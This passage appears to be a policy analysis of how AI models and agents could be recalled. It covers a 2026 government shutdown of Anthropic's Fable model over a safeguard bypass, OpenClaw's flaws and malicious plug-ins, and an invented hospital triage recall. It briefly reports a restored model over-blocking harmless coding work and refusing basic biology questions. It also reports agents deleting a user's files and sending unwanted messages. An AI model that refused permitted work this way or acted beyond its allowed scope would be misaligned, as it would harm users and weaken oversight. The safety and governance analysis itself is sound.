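Other companies put Fable into their products in the three days before the order. AWS (2026), Amazon's cloud business, offered the model for applications in finance, law and engineering, and advertised its ability to work for long periods without intervention. The software platform GitHub (2026) added Fable to its coding assistant, Copilot, on launch day and suspended it throughout Copilot on 12 June.

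Copilot kept working because it offered several models, and Anthropic's older models remained available. A product that depended on Fable alone would have stopped working. The loss of the two models also weakened allied countries' cyber defences, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

Switching to another model partway through a task can make the results inconsistent. Suppose a law firm's agent has checked 1,800 of 3,000 contracts when its model is withdrawn. The firm can finish with an older model, but that model may miss clauses in the last 1,200 that the first would have caught. To apply one standard to all the contracts, the firm would have to recheck the first 1,800 with the older model.

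The hospital triage agent would be a harder case. If its supplier replaced the model on a Friday evening, the hospital would be using a combination of agent and model that nobody had tested on patients. In China, the supplier would probably also have to update its registration. If enough nurses were on duty, it would be safer for them to do the triage until someone had tested the replacement.

### The terms of return

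The models came back in stages. On 26 June, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos to a list of trusted organisations and let its own foreign staff use it. On 30 June, the government lifted the controls on both models. Fable returned to Anthropic's own services worldwide on 1 July, after about 19 days, and to AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft's platform later.

Before the return, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and blocks dangerous ones. According to Anthropic, it blocks more than 99% of attempts to use the method that Amazon found. When a request is blocked, users see a notice and the older Opus 4.8 model answers instead. The classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding. *Fable's Return and Fallout* describes complaints that the restored model was worse at coding tasks and refused basic biology questions.

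Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to powerful new models, faster warnings about ways around its safeguards, and staff and computing power for joint research.

Whether the shutdown prevented much harm is disputed. In Anthropic's tests, weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested could write the same attack demonstration. Most of those models stayed online throughout the shutdown. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but if the result is right, a determined attacker could have used another model. However, officials had to decide before the tests were complete, and a more serious bypass could have done a lot of damage in the meantime.

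The shutdown was a withdrawal. The new classifier brings the case closer to a recall, because Anthropic added it to address a specific fault before supplying the model again. But Anthropic did not accept that the fault justified the order, objecting on 12 June that a narrow bypass should not be cause for "recalling" a commercial model. The classifier also affects only requests made after the model's return.

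### The costs of a central shut-off

Central control is most valuable when a fault is still causing harm. The shopping agent described earlier duplicates 5,000 orders a week. If its provider could stop it as quickly as Anthropic stopped Fable, it would duplicate only about 200 more orders after the decision. No provider could stop an agent that quickly if it ran on users' own machines.

The agent places 50 million orders a week, so shutting it off for three weeks would prevent 15,000 duplicates but also block almost 150 million correct orders. The provider could instead make the agent ask for confirmation before each purchase, much as Waymo took its cars off freeways but kept them in the city. To do this, a provider must know which function is faulty and be able to restrict it separately. Anthropic could not separate users by nationality, and ByteDance and Alibaba apparently did not try to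 separate companions from tutors.

Stopping an agent suddenly can also leave tasks unfinished. If an agent booking a trip stops after paying for the hotel but before buying the flight, its user is left with only the hotel unless the provider arranges a handover. The companion-service rules require providers to set security requirements for ending a service, according to GMT8 Press, but handing over unfinished tasks is a separate problem.

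A shut-off also does not undo earlier mistakes, such as the 50,000 duplicate orders the shopping agent would have placed if its fault had gone unnoticed for ten weeks. Any attack code Fable wrote before 12 June would also remain on the user's computer.

A provider needs records to repair past harm, but it may no longer have them. Anthropic kept Fable's prompts and answers for up to 30 days to detect misuse. When the model returned on 1 July, 22 days after its launch, the company could still have had every conversation. If someone had discovered the bypass in September, most of the summer's records would have been gone.

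The duty to delete personal data when a service closes can make this worse. A provider that shut down a faulty payment agent and promptly erased its logs would protect users' privacy, but it could no longer tell whom it owed a refund.

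## OpenClaw and agents that run on the user's own machine

Anthropic could turn off Fable for everyone within hours, but nobody can do that with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on its user's own computer. Technology companies and local governments helped OpenClaw spread through China in March 2026, while the cybersecurity authorities warned about its faults and some state bodies and banks restricted it. Its developers can publish a fix, but each user has to install it, and many don't. If anyone has a duty to recall such an agent, the companies that package it for customers are probably best placed to do so.

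### Queues, grants and a fading craze

Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer, released OpenClaw in November 2025. It was first called Clawdbot and then Moltbot. On Friday 6 March 2026, Tencent's engineers installed it for free for people who queued outside the company's headquarters in Shenzhen. Gordon (2026), in *‘Raise a lobster’*, put the crowd at nearly 1,000, including students and retirees, while Caixin (2026) counted more than 1,000. Five days later, people also queued at Baidu's offices in Beijing. Users called using the agent "raising a lobster", after the red lobster in its logo. Engineers charged 500 yuan to install it at a customer's home or office, and some also charged to remove it.

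Shenzhen's Longgang district announced grants of up to 10 million yuan for "one-person companies", whose founder is the only shareholder, and the city of Wuxi offered up to 5 million yuan for uses of OpenClaw in robotics and industry.

It is unclear how many copies of OpenClaw there were. On 13 March, an information centre under the Ministry of Public Security said more than 200,000 were active worldwide, about 23,000 of them in China (Zhao, 2026, *China's cybersecurity agency issues warning on AI agent OpenClaw*). For the same month, CFR's *China's platform economy is an AI deployment engine* cites figures from the security company SecurityScorecard of 85,000 in China and 48,900 in the United States. Differences in method probably explain much of the gap. Internet scans miss most copies on laptops behind a home router, so nobody has a full list of the machines a recall would have to reach.

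The craze was over by September. Capelouto (2026), in *OpenClaw agent hype dies down in China*, attributed this largely to difficult installation and the cost of the model, and reported that the United States by then had more copies of OpenClaw than China.

### Warnings and restrictions

Chinese authorities issued a series of warnings about OpenClaw in March. On 10 March the national computer emergency response team, CNCERT, warned about its weak default settings, according to TechNode (2026). The next day a vulnerability database run by the MIIT published "six dos and six don'ts", as Caixin's *Tech Brief (March 12)* (2026) reported. The recommendations were for users to install official updates and give the agent as few permissions as possible, and for companies to keep unapproved copies off their internal networks. A centre under the public security ministry issued its own warning on 13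 March. On 22 March CNCERT and the Cybersecurity Association of China published separate advice for individuals, companies, cloud providers and developers.

According to Huanqiu, industrial companies received a separate warning that the agent might ignore an operator and issue wrong commands, which could stop a production line or damage equipment.

All of this was advice, but the restrictions on state bodies went further. They are known mainly from a Bloomberg report based on anonymous sources, which the Malaysian newspaper The Star carried as *China moves to curb use of OpenClaw AI at banks, state agencies* (2026). Government agencies and state-owned enterprises, including the largest banks, received notices warning them against installing OpenClaw on office devices. Some banned certain employees from installing it, even on personal phones that used the company's network, while others only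 required approval first. The central bank separately warned the financial sector, according to Tom's Hardware's *China bans OpenClaw from government computers and issues security guidelines*.

Some notices also told staff who had already installed the agent to report it, so that their superiors could check the device and possibly remove the software. This is the closest China has come to recalling a self-hosted agent. Employers could do this because they control office computers and can give their staff orders, but the Ministry of Public Security has no list of household laptops.

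### What the agent consists of

OpenClaw is a program that directs an AI model, and it contains no model of its own. Suppose a shop owner asks it to answer customers' emails and reorder stock. Four parts do the work:

- **The program** runs on her computer. It splits the request into steps, remembers what it has done and passes instructions between the other parts.
- **The model** reads each email and decides what to do next. It usually runs on an AI company's servers, which the program calls over the internet, but she can also run one on her own machine.
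- **Credentials** are the passwords and digital keys that let the agent into her email and her supplier's website.
- **Plug-ins**, which OpenClaw calls skills, teach it particular tasks, such as reading invoices. She downloads them from a directory called ClawHub.

A centre under China's public security ministry found that OpenClaw by default accepted connections from any internet address without asking for a login, and stored keys and chat records unencrypted. It said 82 flaws had recently been disclosed, including 12 critical and 21 high-risk ones. It also reported malicious code in 336 of 3,016 plug-ins on ClawHub, or about one in nine. Other failures did not involve an attacker. For example, one user's agent sent hundreds of unwanted messages after it gained access to iMessage.

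The number of flaws would strain any recall procedure. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026) collected 602 security advisories, public notices that each describe a flaw, from 31 January to 15 May, or nearly six a day. By comparison, China had about three consumer product recalls a day in 2025. Most of the flaws in the advisories would not justify a recall, but somebody would have to read every advisory to find the ones that did. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (2026) found that 150 advisories arrived in the second half of February, while developers were still merging fixes for the previous 73.

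### Who could recall each part

| Part | Who could act | What they could do | What would remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program | The OpenClaw project | Publish a repaired version | Every copy whose user doesn't install it |
| Plug-in | ClawHub | Block downloads | Copies that users have already downloaded |
| Model on a server | The model's provider | Refuse the agent's requests | The program and its flaws, perhaps with another model |
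| Model on the user's machine | Nobody outside | Nothing | Everything |
| Credentials | The email, payment or other online service | Cancel them | Local files and accounts with other services |

According to OpenClaw's documentation page *Automatic updates*, automatic updates are off by default. A standard copy checks for new versions and shows a notice, but the user can turn this off. With automatic updates on, the agent can install them only if it runs as a background service that can restart itself.

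Users have reasons to delay updates. An update on 24 March restructured the plug-in system and broke many plug-ins, including one for WeChat, according to DoNews. The shop owner could install a security fix in the evening and find in the morning that her agent no longer answers customers. The project can also be slow to publish updates. It published none for nearly seven weeks before its largest release, on 31 August, according to ifeng's *OpenClaw史上最大更新来了，快凉的龙虾拿到了大结果* (2026).

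ClawHub scans plug-ins for malicious code, blocks downloads of those it judges malicious and rescans the rest daily, according to The Hacker News' *Malicious ClawHub Skills* (2026). The maintainers call the scanning "not a silver bullet". Blocking downloads protects later users but does not delete the plug-in from the shop owner's computer. Rescanning can also miss malicious changes, because 2.9% of the plug-ins in the public security centre's analysis fetched code from elsewhere while running, so their publishers could change what the plug-ins did without changing the files that ClawHub scans. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that the servers behind one early campaign of malicious plug-ins were still active more than three months after the campaign was exposed.

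Model providers can restrict an agent's access to their models without the user's help. On 4 April Anthropic stopped covering the use of OpenClaw and other outside tools under Claude subscriptions and began charging extra for it. Its stated reasons were technical and unrelated to a defect, but the change showed that a provider can treat an agent's requests differently from other traffic. Restricting access is a weak recall measure, because users can switch to one of many competing models, and an attacker who takes over the program through a security flaw can read the files on the machine without the model.

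Cancelling credentials is probably the most useful of the four for stopping immediate harm. If the shop owner's agent starts sending abusive emails, her email service can cancel its key within seconds, whichever version or model she runs. The service first has to recognise the agent, which is difficult if she has given it her own password. The law may help services that want to keep agents out. In *AI Agent regulation*, the journalist Vivian Toh describes a US judge's preliminary injunction ordering the AI company Perplexity to keep its browser agent out of password-protected Amazon accounts. The ruling suggested that the user's permission might not be enough without Amazon's.

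Now suppose the shop owner runs a model on her own computer, has turned off update checks and uses the agent only to sort invoices on her hard drive. Even if the project, ClawHub, every model provider and every online service acted against her version, it would keep running until someone with access to the computer stopped it.

### A repair that most exposed copies lacked

On 29 January 2026 the project released version 2026.1.29, which fixed several serious flaws, including one that could give an attacker full control of the agent if its user clicked on a malicious link. HEAL Security cites SecurityScorecard data from February showing that 78% of the copies exposed to the internet still ran older versions, identifiable by the agent's former names. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances* reports that the same company found 63% of the deployments it observed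 to be vulnerable. The two figures may measure different things, but by either one most exposed copies were unsafe.

These figures date from soon after the repair and leave out copies that scans cannot detect. Nobody appears to have published a later count for the same repair. Xiaomi can list the cars that still need an update, but the OpenClaw project can at best identify copies that check for new versions.

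Evidence from other software suggests that a later count would be hard to interpret. *Ollama in the Wild* (2026) tracked internet-facing servers running Ollama, a program for running AI models on one's own machine. For all five flaws it examined, repaired versions spread mainly because the set of exposed servers changed. An outdated server that disappears from such a count may still be running the old version at a new address.

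Warning people directly helps somewhat. *Who Patches the Lightning Network?* (2026), a study of software updates in a Bitcoin payment network, reviews earlier research. Direct warnings raised the rate of repair by about half after the discovery of Heartbleed, a flaw in widely used encryption software, but in another study, most of the operators whom researchers warned never acted. The paper also describes a stricter approach used by Zcash, a digital currency, which makes old versions of its software expire when the network upgrades.

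OpenClaw could do the same and stop working after, say, 60 days without an update. Careless users would then have to choose between updating and losing the agent. But an expiry date could stop a business's agent in the middle of a task. And since the code is open, anyone with some skill could delete the expiry check.

### Who is the producer?

Chinese law requires the producer and seller of a defective product to repair or recall it. In an invented example, volunteers write OpenClaw, a Chinese cloud company sells a ready-to-run version, and a hospital installs that version to write letters to its patients. A fault in the program's memory then puts one patient's fasting instructions into another patient's letter. It is hard to say who the producer and seller are in this case.

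The volunteers made the mistake, but a recall duty would suit them poorly. The August release had 933 contributors, 569 of them new to the project. The author of the faulty line might be a student abroad who has never heard of the hospital. Since Steinberger joined OpenAI, a non-profit foundation has maintained the code, and it could publish a repair. But it has not sold the hospital anything, and the Supreme People's Court's opinion is lenient towards people who give away open-source code and disclose its risks.

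The cloud company looks much more like a producer because it chose the version, sold it and probably put its own name on it. Under a 2002 reply from the Supreme People's Court, a business that puts its name or trademark on a product to present itself as the maker counts as the producer. The company could argue that it sells a service, or that software is not a product, and no Chinese court appears to have decided either point for a packaged agent.

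The hospital chose to use the agent on patients, though it neither made nor sold it. Of the three, only the hospital knows who received which letter, so it would have to correct the wrong ones no matter who repaired the code. If its staff had added plug-ins or rewritten the agent's instructions, the cloud company could argue that the hospital had caused the fault.

A law could give developers, providers, deployers and users separate duties. The Nanjing University scholars' draft AI law does this, according to AI Safety China.

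### Should packagers and deployers carry the duty?

The best argument for putting the duty on packagers is that there are few of them and they can reach many copies. ifeng cites an April count of at least 14 leading Chinese companies with such products, including Tencent's QClaw and ByteDance's ArkClaw. In SecurityScorecard's February data, reported by Techzine, 45% of the exposed copies ran on Alibaba Cloud, so one company could contact the renters of about 18,000 copies. Packagers also earn money from the agent and helped spread it. China Daily (2026) reports that all the major Chinese cloud platforms offered one-click installation by the time of CNCERT's alert on 10 March.

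*Guidelines released to curb OpenClaw security risks* (Cui, 2026) reports that the advice of 22 March already calls on cloud providers to assess security, strengthen the basic protection of their servers and secure their supply chains. A binding version could require a packager to record which customer has which version, test each serious repair and install it by default. A deployer such as the hospital would keep its own list of copies, preserve the logs and correct any harm to patients.

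The objection is that this would burden open-source use, which the guidelines also promote in their closing clauses. A small packager with 200 customers who each pay 50 yuan a month would earn 10,000 yuan a month, too little to pay an engineer to assess six advisories a day. Tencent could afford the work, so the duty would favour the largest companies. The freelancers who install OpenClaw for 500 yuan might also count as packagers. One Beijing programmer's installation business took 7,000 orders within weeks, according to CFR, and keeping track of those computers for years would cost far more than the fee.

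Packagers might leave the market, and their customers could then install the original version with nobody responsible for it. Tencent is already closing QClaw, for what it calls business adjustments. TechNode's *Tencent’s QClaw to stop operating on December 24* (2026) reports that users can move to another Tencent agent, WorkBuddy, or download backups until 24 March 2027. Tencent can shut down QClaw, but it has no control over the copies of OpenClaw that its engineers installed in Shenzhen.

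A narrower duty would meet much of the objection. It could apply only to companies that supply an agent commercially for sensitive uses, where clause 11 provides for recall, and only to serious flaws. Of the 82 recent flaws the public security centre listed, 33 were critical or high-risk, so a packager would have less than half as many to deal with. Volunteers, hobbyists and the shop owner would have no new obligations. A hospital that downloaded OpenClaw directly from the project would have to do the packager's work itself. A large hospital might manage that, but a village clinic would be safer buying a packaged version from a company that has to repair it.

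## How a recall of a software agent could work, step by step

None of the guidelines' 38 clauses sets out a recall procedure, so the seven steps below are pieced together from Chinese product law, recalls of cars and medical devices, the EU's AI law and research on how agents recover from mistakes. Most of the work is finding and correcting what the faulty version did before anyone noticed the fault. The usual measure of a recall, the share of units repaired, doesn't count this work.

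### Recall and withdrawal in EU law

EU law already includes a duty to recall AI systems. The AI Act's *Article 3* defines recall as any measure that aims to return an AI system to its provider, take it out of service or disable it once deployers have it. A deployer is a person or organisation that uses the system for anything other than private purposes. Withdrawal means keeping a system that is still in the supply chain from reaching the market. If a company has supplied a triage agent to 30 hospitals and a distributor is about to sell it to ten more, switching the agent off at the 30 hospitals is a recall and stopping the ten sales is a withdrawal.

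This definition of recall does not mention repair. EU law treats repair as a separate kind of corrective action, whereas Xiaomi's software update counted as a recall in China because it removed a defect. The EU definition does cover disabling, which suits hosted agents. Under it, Anthropic's shutdown of Fable in June would look much like a recall, even though the company had not yet repaired anything.

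Under Article 20 of the EU AI Act, a provider that has reason to think its high-risk system breaks the Act must immediately make it comply, withdraw it, disable it or recall it, "as appropriate". It must also inform distributors and, where applicable, deployers. If the system endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights, the provider must immediately investigate the causes, together with any deployer that reported the problem, and tell the authorities. Article 20 does not require the provider to correct decisions the system has already made.

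These duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers. National Law Review gives credit assessment as an example of the first group and medical devices of the second. The authorities that will enforce the duties have had their powers since 2 August 2026, according to Data Protection Report (2026).

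Systems already on the market when the duties start are exempt until their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Few agents would keep the exemption for long if regulators counted a new model as a significant change. If a company under its direct supervision ignores an order to correct a system, the European Union's AI Office can impose penalties of up to 5% of the company's average daily turnover for each day of delay.

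### An invented fault in 300 hospitals

This example and its figures are invented. A triage agent runs in 300 small hospitals. The supplier hosts it for 240 of them, 50 run it on their own servers under a contract with the supplier, and 10 run copies that their own engineers have modified. Each hospital uses the agent only at night, for about four patients.

On 1 March, all 300 hospitals move to version 4.2. In long conversations, this version sometimes loses the last thing the patient typed. For example, a woman describes a stomach ache, adds that her left arm hurts, and gets a ranking that ignores the arm pain. Over ten nights, the agent makes 12,000 triage decisions, and 180 of them (1.5%) are wrong.

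### Step 1: define the defect

The supplier has to describe the fault precisely enough for others to recognise it, and a regulator should check the description. Naming only "version 4.2" is too narrow, because a modified copy may contain the same fault under another name. A description of the behaviour, such as "ignores the patient's last message in conversations of more than 20 messages", is better because a hospital can test for it.

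The test is harder than it looks because the fault appears only in some runs. Agents can behave differently each time, a property that *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) lists among the difficulties of holding anyone accountable for them. If the fault appears in 1.5% of runs, an inspector who replays one conversation will probably see nothing wrong. The chance of seeing it at least once in *n* runs is

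1 − 0.985ⁿ

which reaches 95% at about 200 runs. Using only long conversations would reduce the number.

No triage agent ranks every patient correctly, so the definition also needs an error limit. If the supplier had promised at most 0.5% wrong rankings, version 4.2 would be defective at 1.5%. Without a promised limit, the supplier can call the same results ordinary error. Regulators should require this limit at filing, before anyone has an interest in disputing it.

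### Step 2: detect and report it

Hospital staff are the most likely to notice a wrong ranking, but each hospital has too few errors for staff to see a pattern. The average hospital makes 40 decisions in ten nights, of which 0.6 are wrong. A nurse who catches one may attribute it to chance. The supplier would see the pattern only if hospitals reported individual errors and someone combined the reports.

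In clause 9, as translated by Geopolitechs, the three bodies propose sharing information and issuing early warnings about the security of agent supply chains. A similar channel could carry reports of triage errors. The supplier would then notify the hospitals and the regulator, within a day if the deadline for the most serious medical device recalls applied.

Patients can't easily report this fault because, as *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) points out, people affected by an agent may have no access to its interface or records. The woman with the sore arm knows she waited three hours, but not that the agent lost her last sentence. Hospitals could give each patient a copy of the conversation and a number to call.

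Good logs help more than most recovery tools. Hapuarachchi (2026), in *Exercised, Rarely Recovered*, examined public evidence on 50 agent systems (38 practical tools and 12 research systems). The study found 128 reports of people using a recovery mechanism in real work. Only 19 described a full recovery, while 54 described a partial recovery, 45 a failure and ten an unclear result. Logs featured in 25 reports and were the only mechanism with no outright failures. Most of the reports came from GitHub pages where people report faults, so these figures are not failure rates. They are still a good reason to keep the triage conversations, which need strict access controls because they contain health data.

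### Step 3: find the affected copies

The supplier can immediately list the 240 hospitals for which it hosts the agent, and should be able to find the other 50 in its contracts. It may know who runs the ten modified copies but not what their engineers changed.

A version number alone will not identify every affected copy. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) lists instructions, tools, permissions and approval policies as possible parts of a release. The supplier needs a record of at least these, along with the model and the agent's memory.

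| Part | What to record | How a search could still miss a copy |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Name, version and fingerprint | The model's provider changes it without changing the name |
| Instructions | The full text and its date | A hospital adds a line of its own |
| Tools | Every plug-in and outside service, with versions | A plug-in loads another one that is not on the list |
| Permissions | What the agent may read, change or book | Staff widen its access on a busy night |
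| Memory | The starting contents and dated backups | Two identical copies have since stored different things |

A fingerprint here is a short code calculated from a file, and it changes if the file does. Researchers call this kind of record a bill of materials, after the parts lists used in manufacturing. The version in *AgentRiskBOM* (2026) includes the agent's credentials and the points where a person must approve its actions. The version in *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) covers plug-ins, their known flaws and the other plug-ins they depend on.

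With such records, the supplier could search for every copy that uses the same model and the same tool for shortening conversations. The search could miss copies whose records are wrong or incomplete. Users of a closed model would have to trust the provider's statement about which model ran. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) proposes a broader agent bill of materials, which is not yet a standard. The registration platform in clause 4 could hold some of this information, though its listed contents do not include memory or permissions.

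### Step 4: stop or restrict them and hand over unfinished tasks

The supplier can restrict the 240 hosted copies within minutes. At the other 60 hospitals, someone on site has to do it, and the supplier may have to phone them in the middle of the night.

Each hospital should first block new conversations and then list the open ones. A nurse takes over each patient, checks for half-finished bookings, and reads the whole conversation, because a summary written by version 4.2 could leave out the same sentence that the ranking missed. If no nurse is on duty, the hospital has to call one in, so it needs that nurse's name and telephone number before the fault occurs.

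Pausing the agent and resuming it after the repair would be risky. In the reports Hapuarachchi collected, resuming from a saved point led to a full recovery in only one of 27 attempts, and some sessions came back without their settings. A triage agent that lost its new restrictions this way would be more dangerous than one that stayed off.

The stop also has to reach any helper agents. A user of the coding agent Kilo Code found that its revert command undid the main agent's edits but not its sub-agents' edits. In the hospital, a separate helper might keep sending patients appointment times based on the wrong rankings. The recall also has to cancel old approvals. A user of Google's Gemini CLI, another coding agent, clicked "allow always" to get a stuck installation moving, and the agent then ran a command that deleted files across the user's home folders.

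### Step 5: repair, roll back or replace, then retest

The supplier can write a corrected version 4.3, return the hospitals to version 4.1 or replace the agent with another product. Going back to 4.1 is probably fastest, since the supplier knows how it behaves. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) recommends preparing and testing a rollback in advance. The rollback package should include the old settings, the versions of connected tools and a way to make the agent's memory work with the older software.

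After a rollback, the older version of the software can still act on mistakes the newer version saved. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) explains that a fault may continue to have effects through summaries, caches, skills and copies even after someone removes its source. Version 4.2 might have saved a note that the woman has "recurrent indigestion". If version 4.1 reads that note in April, it could rank her too low again.

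Erasing everything saved since 1 March would remove the note, but also any allergies that nurses correctly recorded that week. Similarly, the coding agent Aider's undo command removed one user's unsaved work along with a bad edit. The supplier should instead mark every note the faulty version wrote and have staff check those that affect treatment.

Someone other than the repair team should then retest the agent. A version that still failed 1.5% of the time would complete 200 runs without an error about once in 20 attempts. After 3,000 error-free runs, the tester could be about 95% confident that the failure rate was below 0.1%.

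The agent can do limited work in the meantime. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) describes a coding agent that must pass a new evaluation after a change to its model, surrounding software or permissions. Until it passes, it may propose code but not add it to the product. The repaired triage agent could likewise suggest rankings while a nurse made every decision.

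In the example, the supplier repairs all 240 hosted copies, and 40 of the 50 contract hospitals install the new version. The other ten have nobody available to install it. At the ten hospitals with modified copies, the repair conflicts with the hospitals' own changes.

### Step 6: correct what the agent has already done

The 180 patients with wrong rankings still need a review, and nobody yet knows who they are. The supplier has to search the logs, while the hospitals contact the patients and decide on treatment. If the errors are evenly spread, about 144 of the 180 got their rankings from hosted copies. Hospitals hold the records of the other 36, including six at hospitals with modified copies.

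Checking all 12,000 conversations at three minutes each would take 600 hours. If only 2,000 were long enough to trigger the fault, checking them would take 100 hours. The precise definition in step 1 would therefore save 500 hours of clinical work, and the hospitals would reach the woman with the sore arm sooner.

The repaired agent could help sort the old conversations, but it shouldn't repeat the original task. *When Agents Act Unwatched* warns that repeating a task can make matters worse once an agent has sent an email, issued a refund or cancelled a booking. A triage agent that rebooked all 12,000 patients would leave no appointments for the 180 who need help.

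Suppliers will find few ready-made tools for this step. None of the 38 practical systems that Hapuarachchi examined could reverse the effects of an agent's actions in outside systems. Three research systems had such a function, but it had been tested only on benchmarks. Some harm is also permanent. A hospital can cancel a wrong booking, but it can't undo the damage from a heart attack left untreated for three hours. The strictest checks should therefore come before irreversible actions.

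The same problem affects agents that produce things for other people. If the coding agent described above is confirmed to have behaved harmfully, it is taken down, and its operator must also audit every released product that contains its work and recall those that fail. If an office agent had a similar fault, its mistakes would remain in letters and contracts long after the supplier had repaired the agent.

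### Step 7: verify and close

The supplier now reports that 280 of 300 hospitals have the repair, a completion rate of 93%. The figure is correct, but it counts only installations, not how many of the 180 patients the hospitals have contacted.

| Measure when the supplier asks to close the recall | Result |
|---|---|
| Hospitals with the repair | 280 of 300, or 93% |
| Wrongly ranked patients whose cases staff have reviewed | 0 of 180 |
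| New errors if the other 20 hospitals keep using the faulty version | About 1.2 a night |

A regulator should not close this recall until it has seen the patient reviews and several weeks of results from the repaired version, because a fix can be fully installed and still not work, as happened with Waymo's cars. The 20 remaining hospitals should confirm in writing that they have stopped the agent or repaired it themselves. A hospital that rewrote its copy should also have to test it, because the supplier has not seen the changes and cannot vouch for them.

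Somebody also has to pay for the review. If the supplier's duty ends with the update, each hospital has to pay to find its own affected patients, which gives it a reason to look less carefully. Contracts could make the supplier pay for reviews of decisions made by a defective version. The supplier would then have a strong reason to detect faults early, when there are fewer decisions to check.

### What an agent could do by itself

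Software could speed up several of these steps. *AIR* (Xiao, Sun and Chen, 2026) presents a system that lets an agent respond to its own incidents. A developer writes rules in ordinary language, each with a trigger, a condition to check and a remedy. One rule applies whenever the agent runs code. If the agent has copied a sensitive file into an unprotected folder, it must delete the copy and look for others. The agent then ends the task and writes a new rule that blocks similar plans in future.

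The researchers tested AIR on three types of agent, all using OpenAI's GPT-5. One wrote and ran code, one did household tasks in a simulated home, and one worked in a web browser. The researchers gave the agents risky tasks from existing benchmarks and judged the outcomes by hand. AIR's success rates for detecting incidents, repairing them and preventing them from recurring all exceeded 90%.

When the agents had to work out their own remedies instead of following written ones, the household agent's repair rate fell from 92% to 81% and the browser agent's from 98% to 77%. On repeated tasks, the new blocking rules cut the code agent's incidents from 54 in the first round to six in the second and none in the third. AIR raised no false alarms on 85 safe tasks, although the browser agent completed only eight of its 35. The checks made safe tasks take about 40% longer.

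The headline repair figures leave out many kinds of damage. In 18 of the 25 risk categories for the code agent, the researchers treated repair as not applicable, often because nobody could undo the action, such as posting a sensitive file online. The browser results come from only 47 incidents. The developers also wrote the rules from the benchmarks' descriptions of the risks, whereas the triage supplier did not know that its agent would lose sentences.

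AIR tested how each agent handled an incident in its own environment with its own tools, not how a recall would work across many organisations. The agent did not have to find 299 other copies, persuade a hospital to install an update or trace a patient who had gone home. A 90% repair rate in that setting is therefore weak evidence of how many hospitals would respond to a notice.

AIR also relies on the agent to judge whether something has gone wrong. If version 4.2 loses the patient's last sentence before judging its own ranking, it may conclude that the ranking was fine. Xiao and colleagues suggest passing doubtful cases to a person or another checking system. For a recall, a separate checker that uses a different model would be safer because it would be less likely to share the fault.

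### One faulty model under many agents

In another invented case, the fault is in the language model rather than the triage software. Two hundred agents from different companies run on this model, including a bank's loan agent and a holiday planner. An update has made the model lose sentences in long conversations, so the triage agent misses symptoms and the loan agent misses a company's second source of income. The holiday planner works normally because it has only short conversations.

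The model's provider can restore the old version for everyone who uses the model through its servers. That might repair the triage agent but break another whose supplier had rewritten its instructions for the new version. If 20 of the 200 agents are affected, shutting the model down would also stop the 180 that work. The provider could instead keep both versions running for a few weeks and let each supplier choose after testing. The extra computing would cost money, but it would avoid forcing an untested change on the 180 working agents.

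The provider can't complete the recall alone, because it doesn't know what each agent did with the model's answers. The provider describes the defect, gives the dates when the faulty model was in use and warns every direct customer. Each agent's supplier then tests its own product and, if it finds the fault, warns its users and corrects past decisions. A regulator for AI models could oversee the provider's work, but the bank and hospital regulators would still have to check the suppliers' work.

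Warnings can stop at any link in this chain. If a software company builds the model into a product and sells it under another name, the provider may know the company but not the hospitals that bought the product. Agents can also pass faults to one another. A booking agent with a sound model would still give a patient the wrong slot if it received a wrong ranking. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* recommends analysing, before deployment, how one agent's failure could trigger failures in the agents that depend on it.

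The EU's recall duty only partly covers this case. Article 20 of the EU AI Act applies to providers of high-risk AI systems, and the Act defines general-purpose models separately from the systems built on them. The triage supplier would have a duty under Article 20, but the model's provider would not have the same duty merely because its model caused the problem. A Chinese recall rule could close this gap by requiring model providers to warn their customers of serious defects and record which version was used for each request.

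Downloaded models need different treatment, because the provider cannot change every copy. EU lawmakers similarly allow for how a provider released a system, including as open source, when they explain what corrective measures they consider reasonable under their new ban on AI that produces intimate images without consent. For a downloaded model, the provider could issue a public warning and a corrected file. Companies that sell agents built on the model would be responsible for installing the correction.

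### When to stop an agent and when to restrict it

Stopping a faulty agent can be more dangerous than leaving it running, depending on what replaces it. The 300 small hospitals treat 1,200 patients a night, and the faulty triage agent ranks 18 of them wrongly. Suppose that without the agent, the hospitals would see night patients in order of arrival, and 3% of them, or 36, would wait dangerously long.

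Restricting the agent could be much safer than either. It would still ask about symptoms, but a nurse on call would read the full conversation and decide the ranking. If the nurses caught nine in ten errors, about two patients a night across all 300 hospitals would get a wrong ranking. At five minutes per patient, the reviews would take each hospital 20 minutes a night. The supplier could check how many errors the nurses catch by inserting a few test cases with known errors.

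Restricting an agent is harder to justify when the limit depends on the agent obeying it. An instruction such as "do not rank patients with chest pain" would fail if the agent lost the words "chest pain". Removing its permission to enter rankings in the hospital's system would still work, because the hospital's software enforces that limit. Similarly, a spending cap at the bank would restrict a payment agent even if the agent failed to follow an instruction to spend less.

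A recall should stop an agent completely if nobody knows which function is faulty, if the agent can get around restrictions, or if a mistake would cause serious harm before a person could intervene. An agent that controls a drug pump would usually meet the last condition. The hospital would need to switch to manual control first, since an abrupt stop could interrupt the patient's medicine. If the faulty function is known and a limit outside the agent can contain it, restricting the agent will usually do less harm than stopping it.

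Suppliers have a commercial reason to prefer restricting an agent to stopping it, even when stopping it is safer. A regulator could let the triage supplier restrict the agent immediately and give the supplier 48 hours to show that the restriction works. If the supplier had no evidence by then, the hospitals would have to stop using the agent, with enough nurses in place to take over.
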